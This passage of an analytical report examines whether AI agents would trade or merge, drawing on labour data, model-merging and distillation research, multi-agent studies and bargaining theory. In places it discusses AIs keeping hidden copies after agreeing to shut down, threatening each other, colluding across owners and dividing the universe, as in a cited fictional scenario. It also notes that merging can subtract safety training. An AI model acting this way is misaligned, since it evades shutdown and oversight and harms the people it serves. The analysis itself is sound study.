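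Zhang and colleagues examined US census data on lawyers in 42 states. Among lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working outside law firms rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, but only to 29.0% by 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire relatively more lawyers of their own. The results so far do not support a prediction by the economist Luis Garicano, whom the researchers cite, that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and move work to their clients.

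They are weak evidence against it, though. The employment data end in 2024, and they count lawyers rather than the work lawyers do. If a legal department used AI to handle twice as many contracts with the same staff, the data would not show it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI was not yet reliable enough to replace a law firm on complicated jobs. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests such jobs, the best system met every requirement on about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October. If progress continues at anything like that rate, this obstacle won't last long. Zhang and colleagues work for a company that produces some of the benchmarks they use, but not this one.

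Individuals have changed their behaviour more than companies have. For nearly two decades, between 9.5% and 12.1% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer, but in the 2025 fiscal year 16.8% did. Zhang and colleagues estimate a rise of 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases in the same districts, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. The increase was large in several kinds of case where people have to write their own complaint. In civil rights cases, for example, the share of people suing without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38%.

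The timing fits the spread of ChatGPT but doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause. An individual also has no legal department to maintain, so cheaper drafting can be enough to persuade them to represent themselves. But households did not spend less on lawyers. Many of the people who represented themselves might not otherwise have gone to court, in which case AI created new work without taking any from lawyers.

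Companies may instead be changing which law firms they use. Revenue at the 100 largest American firms rose 13% in 2025, while billable hours in a sample of 50 of them rose only 0.1%. Midsize firms' hours grew roughly 5% in the second half of the year. One explanation is that clients sent simpler work to cheaper firms and kept paying high prices for the rest, but that shift began before generative AI. A supplier may therefore lose work to other suppliers even if its customer doesn't start doing the work itself.

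### Software and factories

In early 2026, investors feared that companies would use AI to write their own software instead of renting it, and an index of software companies fell by about 25% in three months. Klotz (2026) argues in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that this fear was exaggerated for most kinds of software. Running and maintaining a program usually accounts for 60–80% of its lifetime cost. If writing it accounts for 30%, and AI makes the writing 90% cheaper, the total cost falls by only 27%. Software companies can also use the same AI to improve their products.

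Klotz bases this on theory, not on data about companies' choices, and AI may also make maintenance cheaper. His more lasting point is that a company that builds its own software with AI comes to depend on the AI's supplier. Taking over one partner's work can create a need for another partner, and the company must then decide whether to trade with that partner or integrate with it.

The spread of the internet in the 1990s is an older test of what happens when working with outsiders becomes easier. Chris Forman and Kristina McElheran used US census data that show whether a factory sends its output to another plant in the same company or sells it to someone else. *The Digital Reorganization of Firm Boundaries*, an early version of the research, studied roughly 2,500 plants and found that when plants used information technology to coordinate with outside partners, the share of output going to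 plants in the same company fell significantly. The published article, *Production Chain Organization in the Digital Age* (2025), uses data on more than 5,600 plants.

This evidence is more relevant to merger than the growth of retail chains is, because a factory and the plant that uses its products depend on each other. The internet also made communication inside a company easier, so the finding suggests that *T* fell by more than *A* did for these plants. It is less certain which change caused the other, because a company that already planned to sell more to outsiders had good reason to invest in technology for doing so.

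Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite evidence that companies that spend more on information technology grow larger, mainly in sales. This is compatible with the factory study, because technology can help a company sell more of what it already makes and rely more on other companies for the rest.

### When the agents are the parties

These studies cover organisations made of people, who have their own careers and opinions, so *A* was not close to zero in any of them. It might be much closer to zero between two AI agents with the same aims. The internet moved factories towards outside trade when integration was still expensive, so its effect gives little reason to expect the same result when integration is almost free.

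Some experiments on AI systems are more direct, but they don't settle the question either. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which teams of AI agents often did no better than a single good agent, and sometimes did worse. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and each team worked for one user, so its members had no owners with conflicting interests. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2022 experiment in which learning agents cooperated better when they could sign formal contracts with each other. That suggests contracts can help AI agents with different goals, but not that contracts cost less than merging.

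*The Coasean Singularity?* assumes that agents act for human principals and sets superintelligent AI aside. Under that assumption, evidence about firms is quite informative, because people decide whether to merge, and they have to agree on a price, satisfy the competition authorities and give up control. The evidence is much less informative about agents that could decide for themselves whether to merge. They would still have to agree on terms, but much of *M* would be the cost of building one working system out of two and checking its aims, which can't be estimated from lawyers' fees and redundancy payments in past company mergers.

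## What can be merged in today's AI systems

Engineers can already build one AI system out of two in several ways. Weight merging, which combines two models' parameters, takes very little compute but works well only when the models are closely related. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, works for almost any pair. Developers can also keep the agents separate and run them as a team, and several recent studies measure when a team outperforms a single agent.

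### Adding changes together

Weight merging usually starts with fine-tuned models, which developers make by training copies of one base model a little further, each for a particular job. Suppose a base model has only two parameters, set to (2, 5). Training one copy on legal work changes them to (3, 5), and training another on medical work changes them to (2, 3). Averaging the two fine-tuned models gives (2.5, 4), which keeps half of each change.

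Task arithmetic adds the changes themselves to the base model. The legal change is (1, 0) and the medical change is (0, −2), so the result is (3, 3), which keeps both in full. In general,

θ = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀)]

where θ₀ is the base model, θ₁ and θ₂ are the specialists, and engineers choose the scale λ by testing. With λ = ½ this is the plain average.

The example works because the two jobs changed different parameters. If medical training had also lowered the first parameter by 1, it would have cancelled the legal change. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) lists more than half a dozen later methods that build on task arithmetic, many of them meant to reduce this interference. These methods may not be worth the trouble, since *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (Fan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent test on the kind of fine-tuned models people publish,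 in which only task arithmetic reliably helped.

Models fine-tuned from the same base can merge because their weights are still close together, and the weights in between usually perform well too. This is usually not true of models trained separately, even if they have learned the same thing. For example, suppose a network has two units, each of which multiplies the input by a weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then adds the two results. With weights 1 and −1, it outputs the absolute value of its input, so both 3 and −3 give 3. A second network with weights −1 and 1 does exactly the same, but averaging the two networks gives weights 0 and 0, which output 0 for every input.

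Researchers call this permutation symmetry, because changing the order of the units leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. A layer of only ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so two training runs are very unlikely to arrive at the same one. In the example, an engineer could swap the second network's units before averaging, and the merged network would work perfectly. Git Re-Basin, a method from 2023, searches for such a reordering in larger networks, and ZipIt, a later method, joins units that respond to similar features. *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer* (2026) notes that these methods still need both models to have the same architecture, and that researchers have demonstrated them mainly on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

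### Models of different sizes

Fan and colleagues tried a cruder method on larger models, using pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family. One pair had 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. They padded the smaller model to the size of the larger one, with filler chosen to leave its behaviour almost unchanged, and then took a weighted average of the two models.

The two original models averaged 0.704 and 0.742 on 16 benchmarks, and the best merged model averaged 0.753. The researchers tried four mixing ratios and chose the best, so part of this small gain may be luck. All four ratios gave one of the models at least 96% of the weight. Mixes closer to half and half often collapsed.

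Two agents that wanted to merge on equal terms could not use this method, because it produces one model with a trace of another, and the mixing ratio depends on what the network can tolerate, not on what the agents agreed. Both models came from the same developer, which probably made them easier to combine than models from rival companies would be.

Merging two models requires the parameters of both, which is another obstacle for rivals. Some developers publish their parameters, but the companies with the strongest models generally don't. A company that gave its parameters to a partner would have nothing left to bargain with, since the partner could then run the model without the company's help.

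### Aims and safety training after a merge

Safety training changes a model's parameters, as any other training does. If only one of two specialists has had it, a plain average of their parameters keeps half of the change. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the parameters, so the merged model might refuse nearly all dangerous requests or hardly any.

Task arithmetic can also subtract a change. Someone with both a base model and its safety-trained version could calculate the difference between them and try to remove it from other models descended from the same base. The same technique can also help safety, and Song and Zheng include safety alignment among the uses of merging.

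Some results from Fan and colleagues show that it is hard to predict a merged model's behaviour. On a benchmark that tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a length limit, one pair of models scored 0.448 and 0.465, and the model merged from them scored 0.564. Another pair scored 0.465 and 0.423, and their merged model scored 0.488. Each merged model outscored both of its originals. Higher scores are welcome on this benchmark, but two agents that had negotiated a compromise between their aims would want a merged model that fell somewhere between them.

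None of the 16 benchmarks tests whether the merged model still refuses dangerous requests, or what it would try to achieve when working alone. A merged model can therefore score better on all of them even if it has lost some of its safety training.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation doesn't require matching parameters, because the student model learns from text that the teacher model produces. It works across architectures, and the student's developer doesn't need to see the teacher's parameters. A company that sells access to a model has to give customers its outputs, so it can't easily withhold them from someone who wants to copy the model.

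In February 2026, Anthropic complained of 16 million exchanges used for distillation. At 10p each, they would have cost £1.6 million, which is little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. This kind of distillation resembles absorption, except that the teacher model keeps its abilities and may lose only customers.

The dispute grew during the year. In September, the US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, and Anthropic separately attributed campaigns to seven laboratories in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs, as reported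 in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The findings suggest that the practice is widespread, but they don't show how far behind the Chinese models would be without it.

AI companies can make their models somewhat harder to copy, but this has limited effect while a rival sells something similar. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. After Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls, many Chinese developers turned to Google's model, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

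Some companies that could copy rivals' models choose not to. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Companies that do train on a rival's answers still need computing power. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accused of distillation, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

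So far, distillation has not ended the students' dependence on their teachers. The teachers keep improving, and developers who want the latest abilities have to go back to them for more answers. As long as the students lag behind, these developers have a reason to want the teachers to survive, though not a reason to pay them fairly.

### When a team beats one agent

A developer can also keep agents separate and have them work together. Comparisons with a single agent are often unfair, because a team of five uses at least five times as much computing power. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalyses nine studies to account for this. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, but a simple vote among five agents that did not communicate was right 74.7% of the time. Across the nine studies, teams averaged about 4 percentage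 points worse than single agents that could make several attempts or had a matched budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer an explanation. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that agents would write to each other after reading it. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from, so

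*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, and gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens (short pieces of text) to think with. The single agent did at least as well except on the smallest budget, which was too small for useful reasoning. They expect teams to catch up when the material is so long or messy that one agent can't use it properly.

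The argument assumes that one agent could read everything. Agents with different owners often can't, because each has private files, and trade should be most useful between such agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a version of this by giving each agent in a debate only part of the evidence. The agents chose from four answers and did worse than random guessing. Having the right facts between them was clearly not enough, though the experiment used only one openly available model and stronger models may do better.

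The type of task matters at least as much. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, giving teams and single agents the same limit on total steps. Teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis, where several agents could research filings and news at once. They did much worse at making objects in the video game Minecraft. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, who used up their allotted steps on messages. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

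That last finding suggests that teams will matter less as models improve, but some later results suggest otherwise. *EvoMAS* (2026) describes a system that evolves a team's design instead of using a fixed one. Its teams fixed more software bugs than single agents with similar or larger budgets. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained to work in teams, with a bonus for delegating and communicating. Its teams beat single agents at every time limit, though the teams were allowed to use more computing power.

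| Study | Task | Single agent | Team | What the two had in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (best design) | Limit on total steps |
| Kim and colleagues | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0–34.6% | Limit on total steps |
| Tran and Kiela | Questions needing several facts | 39.0% | 38.0% (debate) | 500 thinking tokens |
| *EvoMAS* | Fixing software bugs | 37.8% (best of ten tries) | 42.7% | Similar token budget; the single agent used more |
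| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Rebuilding programs | 20.4% | 30.0% | Eight hours, but not computing power |

### Several small teams

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains at equal computing power. The researchers ran copies of one Qwen model for 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing proofs that a computer can check. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

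If attempts have an average score μ and a spread σ, the best of *N* attempts will score about

μ + *a*σ

where *a* grows slowly with *N*. It is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The formula predicts about 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. A team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gets no benefit from the spread. Its members also tend to copy each other until they are all pursuing the same idea. This is some support for Branwen's case for outside competition, although one developer can run all ten teams.

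The members of these teams were equals who posted notes on a shared forum. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge and stopped the others from talking to each other, the teams did worse than agents working alone on all three reported tasks. The workers had to wait for the manager, and every discovery had to pass through it. Patel's automated firm, with its one central mind, could have the same problem, but Kim and colleagues found that a central coordinator worked best for financial analysis.

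Teams can also combine strong and weak models. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program by studying its behavior. Teams of only strong models beat a single strong agent but cost three to seven times as much. A strong leader with cheap helpers that only explored and planned got 47.5% of that improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the cheap helpers wrote the code, the team did worse than the strong agent alone. A strong agent may therefore keep weaker partners to explore, and do the work itself.

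### Training one model to replace a team

If a team of agents works well, its developer can try to distil the team into one model. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate questions over several rounds. They kept the records of debates that led to right answers, especially those in which an agent noticed its mistake after criticism, and used them to train one smaller model.

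The trained models improved by 4.8% on average and did only slightly worse than a debating team. The gains were typically 4–6% on questions like those in the training data and 1–3% on other kinds. The models improved least on medical questions, probably because these depend more on facts than on reasoning. The experiments did not cover agents that use tools or keep long memories.

Like Dai's two AIs, the developer can spend a lot of resources once or a little many times, and should train the single model if there are enough questions to answer. The members of the team do not take part in this decision. Most of the teams were copies of one model, so in those cases no separate party was displaced.

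### Ten thousand agents with one owner

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages along the way. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes 10,000 agents running on a single unreleased model, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

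These agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI replaced partway through with a version that had more training. OpenAI also took agents off other problems when this one began to look promising. It used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the other groups.

The project is good evidence for Dai's argument that copies of one AI can work together on a scale that would be very hard for people. It provides little evidence about trade, because no agent owned its results, charged for them or could refuse to share them, so they had nothing to bargain over and faced no risk of hold-up. Agents with different owners would have had to settle who paid for the computing and who got the credit.

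Something closer to that situation arose between people. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were studying a closely related problem at the same time. By OpenAI's account, it started its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough, and contacted the two only after it had finished and checked its own proof. Only a rumour had passed between the two sides before that contact, although ideas moved freely among 10,000 agents inside one company.

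### Sharing what copies learn

Even copies with one owner can't yet share everything they learn. In these projects they shared text, such as forum posts, messages and summaries. Sharing text can work quickly. In one run that Wang and colleagues studied, six of eight teammates had resubmitted a colleague's better solution within ten minutes. But each agent can read only a limited amount. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, and scores on all four tasks were lower at 100 than at 64.

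Alternatively, each copy could learn by changing its own parameters. Commenters on *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* raised the problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Gietelink Oldenziel expected that whatever eventually lets models learn continuously will also solve this problem.

Weight merging might help, because copies of one model start from the same weights. If one copy spent a month working in a hospital and another at a shipping line, both sets of weight changes could be added to the original model. This should work best while the changes are small and affect different parameters. The longer the copies work apart, the more their changes are likely to conflict, so the copies that would gain the most from merging may be the hardest to merge.

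## Whether agents with different goals can agree on a merger

Copies of one model that work for one owner can pool what they learn without first negotiating over how to use it. Two AIs with different goals would have to agree on the merged agent's goals, and then make sure that they both go through with the merger.

### The values handshake

The blogger Scott Alexander told a story about such a deal. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two AIs fought when they met, the loser might lose everything, both would put resources into weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and the winner might end up too weak to resist a third party.

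In the story, which the forum page *Values handshakes* reproduces, both AIs can predict how a war would go, and they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning. So instead of fighting, both rewrite themselves as a new AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander thinks this is better than a treaty that divides the universe, partly because a merged AI would present a united front to outsiders.

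A merged AI could also put every resource to its best use. Suppose one asteroid has enough metal for 300 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks, and another has enough for 100 paperclips or 300 thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each asteroid, they make 200 paperclips and 200 thumbtacks, but the merged AI can make 300 of each. Two separate AIs could get the same result by swapping their halves, so the merger saves only the effort of arranging the swap.

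### A weighted sum of goals

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 supports mixing goals in fixed proportions. Harsanyi wanted to know how an impartial observer should judge what is good for a group of people. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018) call the theorem one of his main arguments for utilitarian ethics.

It has two conditions. First, the individuals and the observer must all follow expected utility theory, which means that they value a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Second, if every individual is indifferent between two options, the observer must be indifferent too. The observer's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. For two AIs and their successor, this is the weighted sum that Dai proposed.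 The weights can't be negative if the successor also prefers whatever both AIs prefer.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a version closer to a merger. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better for one party without being worse for another. If the parties have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights.

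A graph shows why. Each plan is a point, with the first AI's expected utility on one axis and the second AI's on the other. The successor could choose between two plans at random, with any odds, so every point on the straight line between them is available too. The available points therefore form a shape with no dents, and a straight line can rest against any point on its outer edge. The slope of that line gives the weights.

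The theorem leaves the choice of weights open. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* points out that a plan can be Pareto-optimal even if it serves one party and ignores the other, who would never accept it. The AIs also have to agree on units for their utilities. An AI could multiply all its utilities by ten without changing its own choices, but in the weighted sum this would have the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten.

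All this assumes that each AI has a utility function to put into the sum, and today's language models may not have one. Dai replied to this objection that the AIs would not have to write their goals out as formulas. They could isolate the part of each network that scores outcomes and have the successor maximise a weighted average of the two scores. If an AI's goals were too entangled with the rest of it for this, Dai expected AIs with separable goals to outcompete it, because they could merge. But AIs with separable goals would have to be nearly as capable as the others, and whether anyone can build them is an open question.

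### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units and leave the other 80 to the winner. The first AI would win with probability 0.6, so it can expect 48 units from a war, and the second can expect 32. These amounts are their disagreement points, meaning what each can expect if bargaining fails. An agreement would save the 20 units that a war would destroy. If they split those units equally, the first AI gets 58 and the second gets 42.

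They don't have to share it equally. The first AI should accept anything over 48 units and the second anything over 32, so both would prefer any division between 48–52 and 68–32 to a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a range exists for states under quite general conditions: war is costly, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and they can divide whatever they are fighting over.

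The AIs now need a successor that will deliver the 58–42 split. It might seem natural to give their goals weights of 0.58 and 0.42. But if each AI values every unit equally, a successor that spends *x* units on the first AI's goals gets a total score of

0.58*x* + 0.42(100 − *x*) = 42 + 0.16*x*

The score is highest when *x* is 100, so the successor would spend everything on the first AI's goals. The second AI would get nothing, although it could have expected 32 units from a war. Any other unequal weights would also give everything to one side. With equal weights, every division gets the same score, so the successor has no reason to choose one over another.

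Alexander's merged AI has the same problem if 60–40 refers to the weights on paperclips and thumbtacks. If a gram of metal makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, the AI would make only paperclips. If someone then found a way to make two thumbtacks from a gram, the AI would switch entirely to thumbtacks, because 2 × 0.4 is more than 0.6.

The AIs could instead use a lottery, and build a successor that has a 58% chance of serving only the first AI and a 42% chance of serving only the second. Each would then expect as much as it would get from the split. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

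The AIs could instead require the successor to spend 58 units on one set of goals and 42 on the other. This rule is easy to understand, but it is more like a treaty that one program administers than a single set of aims.

A weighted sum works better if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose each AI's utility is the logarithm of the units it gets. The successor then maximises

0.58 ln *x* + 0.42 ln(100 − *x*)

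The merged AI keeps moving units to the first AI's goals until one more would be worth the same on either side, where 0.58/*x* = 0.42/(100 − *x*). This gives *x* = 58, so the weights now produce the 58–42 split. But AIs with these goals would also bargain differently. The logarithm falls without limit as *x* approaches zero, so neither AI would accept any risk of ending up with nothing. They would prefer almost any division to a war, so 58–42 would no longer be the obvious compromise.

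### Agents that disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem can also fail if the two parties have different beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. But it could give the whole cake, worth 30 to either of them, to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each is 90% sure of getting the cake and so expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this plan, which is a bet on the colour. Critch and Russell prove that a robot with fixed weights can't do as well for both. If the weights are nearly equal, it halves the cake whatever the colour. If they are very unequal, it gives the whole cake to the same person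 every time.

In a note at the end of *trade or merge?*, Dai had proposed that a merged AI should use a weighted average of the two AIs' beliefs and a weighted average of their utility functions. With equal weights, a robot built this way would assign equal probability to red and green and cut the cake in half, so Alice and Bob would both reject it and choose the bet.

Critch and Russell worked out that a successor instead has to use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It also has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the successor has since observed. Suppose two AIs start with equal weights, and then something happens that the first thought 80% likely and the second thought 20% likely. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to add up to 1. A second event with the same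 probabilities would change them to about 0.94 and 0.06.

A merger of equals could therefore end up serving one partner almost exclusively. Both would agree to this at the start, because each expects to be the better predictor. Critch and Russell point out that both must also keep to the contract after its bets are settled. If two countries share an AI, there is a serious risk that the one that loses influence will break the contract, since it still has an army. Two AIs that had handed everything to their successor would not pose this risk, because neither could back out.

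It isn't clear how much AIs would disagree in practice. The result assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't change its mind. Fearon cites another argument by Harsanyi, that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimates. AIs that could share everything they know might therefore have little to bet on. If one knew more, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests the other might give up some of its weight in exchange for the information.

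Dai doubted that Critch's argument applies to every kind of AI. Dai expected that AIs able to merge would use a decision-making method that survives merging, so that two such AIs would combine into a third of the same kind. Updateless decision theory might be such a method, though Dai had not thought about it for long. An agent that follows this theory chooses the best overall plan from its original point of view and does not reconsider it after each observation.

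Part of Critch and Russell's proof gives this suspicion some support. They show that the best plan for two parties is also the best plan for a single agent that doesn't know which party is right about both the facts and the goals. That agent could settle the bets by following its original plan, without a special rule for changing the weights. But the better predictor would still gain influence, so Dai's doubt seems to affect how to describe the successor more than whom it ends up serving.

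### Making the deal binding

A fair bargain is of little use if one side can break it. Dai gave the example of two countries that both know that A would conquer B with a probability of 0.9, in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A lost the roll, it would still have its army and could attack anyway. Its chance of conquering B would then be

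0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

so B should refuse to roll. A could offer to pay B to surrender, but once in control it could take the payment back. A lottery between two AIs has the same flaw unless they give up the means to fight before they draw.

Surprise attacks make binding deals even more important. Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that, in the dispute over 100 units, attacking first would raise either AI's chance of winning by 0.15. The first AI could then expect 0.75 × 80 = 60 units from a surprise attack, and the second could expect 0.55 × 80 = 44. Keeping the peace would take 104 units, but there are only 100 to divide. The prospect of future dealings does not deter an attack, because the victim may not survive to retaliate if the attack succeeds.

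A jointly built successor could solve this problem. The two AIs would agree on a design, build the successor where both can watch, transfer their resources to it and then shut down. Transferring the resources in small alternating steps would reduce what either AI could gain by stopping early. Suppose each AI holds 50 units and the successor will serve both equally. If the first AI hands over everything at once, the second can keep its own 50 units and still benefit from half of the first AI's, leaving it with the equivalent of 75 units and the first AI with 25. If they take turns handing over one unit at a time, the second AI can gain only half a unit by stopping. They could also remove that gain by designing the successor to ignore the goals of any AI that stops early.

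The transfer might also change which AI would win a war. Powell (2006) argues that negotiations can break down when the balance of power is about to undergo a large, rapid shift. This can happen when two sides bargain over something that affects their future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. An AI's computers and money also affect its future strength.

Suppose the second AI expects 42 units from the deal, but its chance of winning a war will fall from 0.4 to 0.1 partway through the transfer. The first AI could then demand new terms. The second AI's disagreement point would be 8 units, so an equal share of the saving would give it 18. If it expects this, it should fight at the start, when it can still expect 32 units from a war. Fearon gives the same explanation for why declining states start wars. They fear the peace they would have to accept once their rival is stronger more than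 they fear a later attack.

Transferring resources slowly does not remove this danger. If each instalment lowers the second AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, the AI loses only 0.8 units each time, which is too little to justify a war. After 30 instalments, though, it is just as weak as if it had handed everything over at once. The second AI is safer if the first gives up resources at the same rate, so that only the successor gains power.

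In Dai's account, the last two blocs have no third party to check on them. They could build a successor together, but they would have to protect the construction site from each other. They would also lose more from a mistake than any earlier pair, because by then each bloc controls a large part of the world.

### Hidden strength and hidden copies

The AIs in the example agree about who would probably win. If each thought it had a 0.7 chance of winning, each would expect 56 units from a war, and no division of 100 units could satisfy both. In this example, a deal is possible only if their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 1.25.

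The agents could try to compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and some advantages disappear when the other side learns about them. Fearon describes this problem in the lead-up to the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. The Russians underestimated the Japanese army. They would not have believed Japan if it had said its forces were good, and Japan would have been less likely to win if it had explained its plans.

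AIs might be able to do better. If the first AI claimed to have a secret weapon, the second could promise it a larger share if an inspection confirmed the claim. The second AI could make the promise binding by writing it into the merged AI's code while the first watched. But this would reveal some of the second AI's secrets, and the first AI would reveal something just by mentioning the weapon. The two might need an inspector they both trust with everything they know, and that inspector would have to be much like the merged AI they are still negotiating over.

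Software is also easier to hide than a person. An AI could hand over its known resources and shut down as agreed, but leave a copy of itself elsewhere with its old goals. This weakens Dai's argument that the AIs need to check only once, because inspecting their successor would not rule out hidden copies. That would require searching every computer that could run one. A successor that controlled nearly all the resources could probably deal with a hidden copy, but the danger is greater early in the transfer, when the successor is still weak.

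### Threats

An AI can also get better terms by making war worse for the other side. Suppose the second AI builds a weapon that would destroy 30 of the 80 units if the first AI won. The first AI can now expect only 0.6 × 50 = 30 units from a war, while the second can still expect 32. An agreement would save 38 units, and if they share the saving equally, the first AI gets 49 units and the second gets 51.

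The weapon raises the second AI's share from 42 units to 51 without anyone using it, so it is worth building if it takes fewer than 9 units to build. The first AI has the same incentive, and the two could waste a lot on weapons before they merge. They could avoid the waste by working out what each could build and bargaining as if they had already built it. But an AI would then get a larger share for its ability to do harm, and it would have a reason to exaggerate that ability. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* leaves open the related problem of how to stop the parties from overstating how well they would do without a deal.

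An AI that never gave in to threats would give others no reason to make them, but it would have to decide what counts as a threat. The first AI's original 58 units depended on its ability to win a war, and that is also a threat. If the AIs had started with 50 units each and treated conquest as extortion, neither would have accepted less than 50. *Values handshakes* lists the ROSE value, a threat-resistant way of bargaining proposed in 2022, but there is no generally accepted line between hard bargaining and extortion.

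### Three AIs and an enforcer

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which AIs make several deals of this kind. It gives a concrete picture of what such deals might involve, but it can't show that they would work.

In the scenario, Agent-4, an American AI, and Deep-1, a Chinese AI, form something like a "corporate merger". They create a joint entity from hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs and spread it throughout the Chinese company's work, so that neither partner will betray the other. They don't combine their goals, and they later negotiate for separate shares of the universe. In this report's terms, this is closer to a very tight partnership than to a merger.

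Two American companies also merge in the usual way. The smaller company's shareholders get 40% of the combined business, which adopts the larger company's AI, Elara-3, as its only flagship model. The deal compensates the smaller company's owners but gives its AI no say in Elara-3's goals.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 (formerly Deep-1) later bargain with Elara-3, which represents the United States. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, but they could do enormous damage first. They offer to leave Earth to Elara-3 in return for a share of everything else. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space and Agent-4 25%, while Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The weaker side gets three-quarters of space because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything. The weapon in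 the example above works in the same way.

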